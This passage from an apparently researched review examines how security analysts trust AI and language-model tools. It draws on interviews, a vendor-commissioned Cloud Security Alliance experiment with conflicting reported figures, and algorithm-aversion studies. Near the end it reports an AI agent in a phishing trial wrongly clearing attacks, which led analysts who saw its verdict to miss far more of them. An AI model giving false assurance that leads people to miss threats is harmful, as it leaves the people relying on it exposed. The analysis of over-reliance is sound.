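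Interviews with people whose jobs the researchers could check gave similar results. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of new threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation, but they put more of the blame on their own centres, which weren't ready for the tools, and on people's tendency to rely too much on the models.

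The interviewees worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they imagined handing more work to the tools. Some of this concern may come from the interview, because the researchers presented over-reliance as one of five risks to discuss. The interviewees wanted to adopt the tools despite their doubts, and said competition left them little choice.

Delegating reports and summaries to a language model may be less safe than practitioners assume. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by a language model often contained errors or left out critical details. An analyst who reads only the summary can't notice the missing details.

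### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The most favourable survey result comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry organisation. Its *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that 94% of participants viewed AI in cybersecurity more positively after using an AI agent. Dropzone AI, which makes the agent, acknowledges in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study. The Alliance says the company supported the project but had no influence on its content.

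The study was also an experiment. In July and August 2025, the Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying levels of security experience to work with the agent or with ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Researchers scored their work against model answers written by experts. People with the agent took 58 minutes on the storage alert and 30 on the login alert, compared with 105 and 78 for people with ordinary tools.

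They were also more accurate, but published accounts disagree about how much.

| Account | Storage alert, with agent | Storage alert, without | Login alert, with agent | Login alert, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI | 97% | 68% | 85% | 63% |
| Virtualization Review | 97% | 86% | 85% | 81% |

The Alliance's press release gives gains of 22% on the storage alert and 29% on the login alert. Dropzone's figures imply the same numbers swapped, with gains of 29 percentage points on the storage alert and 22 on the login alert. The figures in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) imply gains of 11 and 4 points. All the accounts report that the agent helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

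The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it covers only the people who used the agent, not all 148 participants. These people also liked AI before they started, rating it 8.3 out of 10 on average according to one Dropzone page and 8.6 according to another. Those ratings contradict the company's claim, on the report's download page, that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates.

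The survey of the agent's users may also have had few respondents. Its published results include 6%, 12%, 47%, 53%, 82%, 88%, 94% and 100%, and each corresponds, when rounded, to a whole number of people out of 17. If 17 people answered, 94% would mean 16 of them. A larger group could produce the same percentages, but that would be quite a coincidence.

Even a large majority would show only that people liked the agent. The Alliance's summary doesn't report what they did when the agent was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether their trust was justified. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although by Dropzone's figures one group was right much more often than the other. Virtualization Review took the similar ratings as a sign that the agent had not made people overconfident, but they could equally mean that the people working without it were overconfident.

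### Whether control raises trust

The closest experimental evidence on whether correcting a detector raises trust by itself comes from forecasting. People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

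The participants who could make changes also performed better, because they used a good algorithm more often. The same willingness to rely on the algorithm would do harm if it were worse than the person using it. The studies differ from most feedback to anomaly detectors, since participants adjusted individual forecasts and didn't teach the algorithm anything. They show that control can increase reliance, but not how much an analyst's trust would rise after a month of labelling alerts.

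Banstola and colleagues studied a university's security centre for about 14 months. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use an agent that the researchers had built to investigate alerts and draft reports. The analysts could rewrite its instructions, for example to change the order of its searches or the layout of its reports, and some kept several versions for different investigations.

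The analysts reused the agent's output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. Those who did more to shape its behaviour also became more comfortable trusting its output. Banstola and colleagues conclude that control encouraged adoption but think that making the output easy to check mattered more. During the trial, for instance, they added screenshots of the web pages the agent had consulted.

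Control may have led analysts to trust the agent, but analysts who already liked it also had more reason to spend time adjusting it. Their changes may also have made it more useful. To isolate the effect of control, researchers could give two groups identical detectors, invite only one group to submit corrections, and leave both detectors unchanged. They could then plant errors to test whether the group that submitted corrections had become less careful.

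Reusing a report suggests that an analyst relied on it, but doesn't prove that the report was right. The analyst may have checked every line or pasted it in without reading it. The agent saved its heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of their time per alert, but that estimate is based on the analysts' memory of how long the work took by hand.

### What people say and what they do

Practitioners who are cautious about language models may still use them often. Of the 25 whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, 19 used them at least several times a week. Managers and security chiefs used them most, and four of the six used them daily, while none of the seven analysts did. Someone can distrust a model's verdict on an attack and still let it draft an email, so a manager's opinion of a tool may come from quite different work than an analyst's.

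Reddit contributors often said that a model shouldn't act on its own, yet one described a team that used language models to assess large numbers of low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to a person. Deciding that nobody needs to see an alert is also an action, and mistakes of this kind are harder to notice than a wrongly blocked account. In the phishing trial, too, the agent did the most damage when it wrongly cleared attacks. Analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while those who worked without it missed 17%.

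People who complain about a detector may also rely on it heavily. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with large numbers of poor alerts by suppressing whole categories or by reading only the alerts that the tool rates as severe. An analyst who reads only the severe alerts might give the detector a low score on a questionnaire while relying on its severity ratings to choose which attacks to look for.

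The retailer Target installed a $1.6 million detection system months before its 2013 breach. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore passed the system's alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the attackers' software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most security centres avoid automatic responses because frequent false alarms have made staff afraid of disrupting the business.

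The same caution applies to opinions in other fields. Fraud analysts felt more confident in their decisions when they saw explanations, but they were no more accurate. The satellite engineers who praised MTV had helped to design it.
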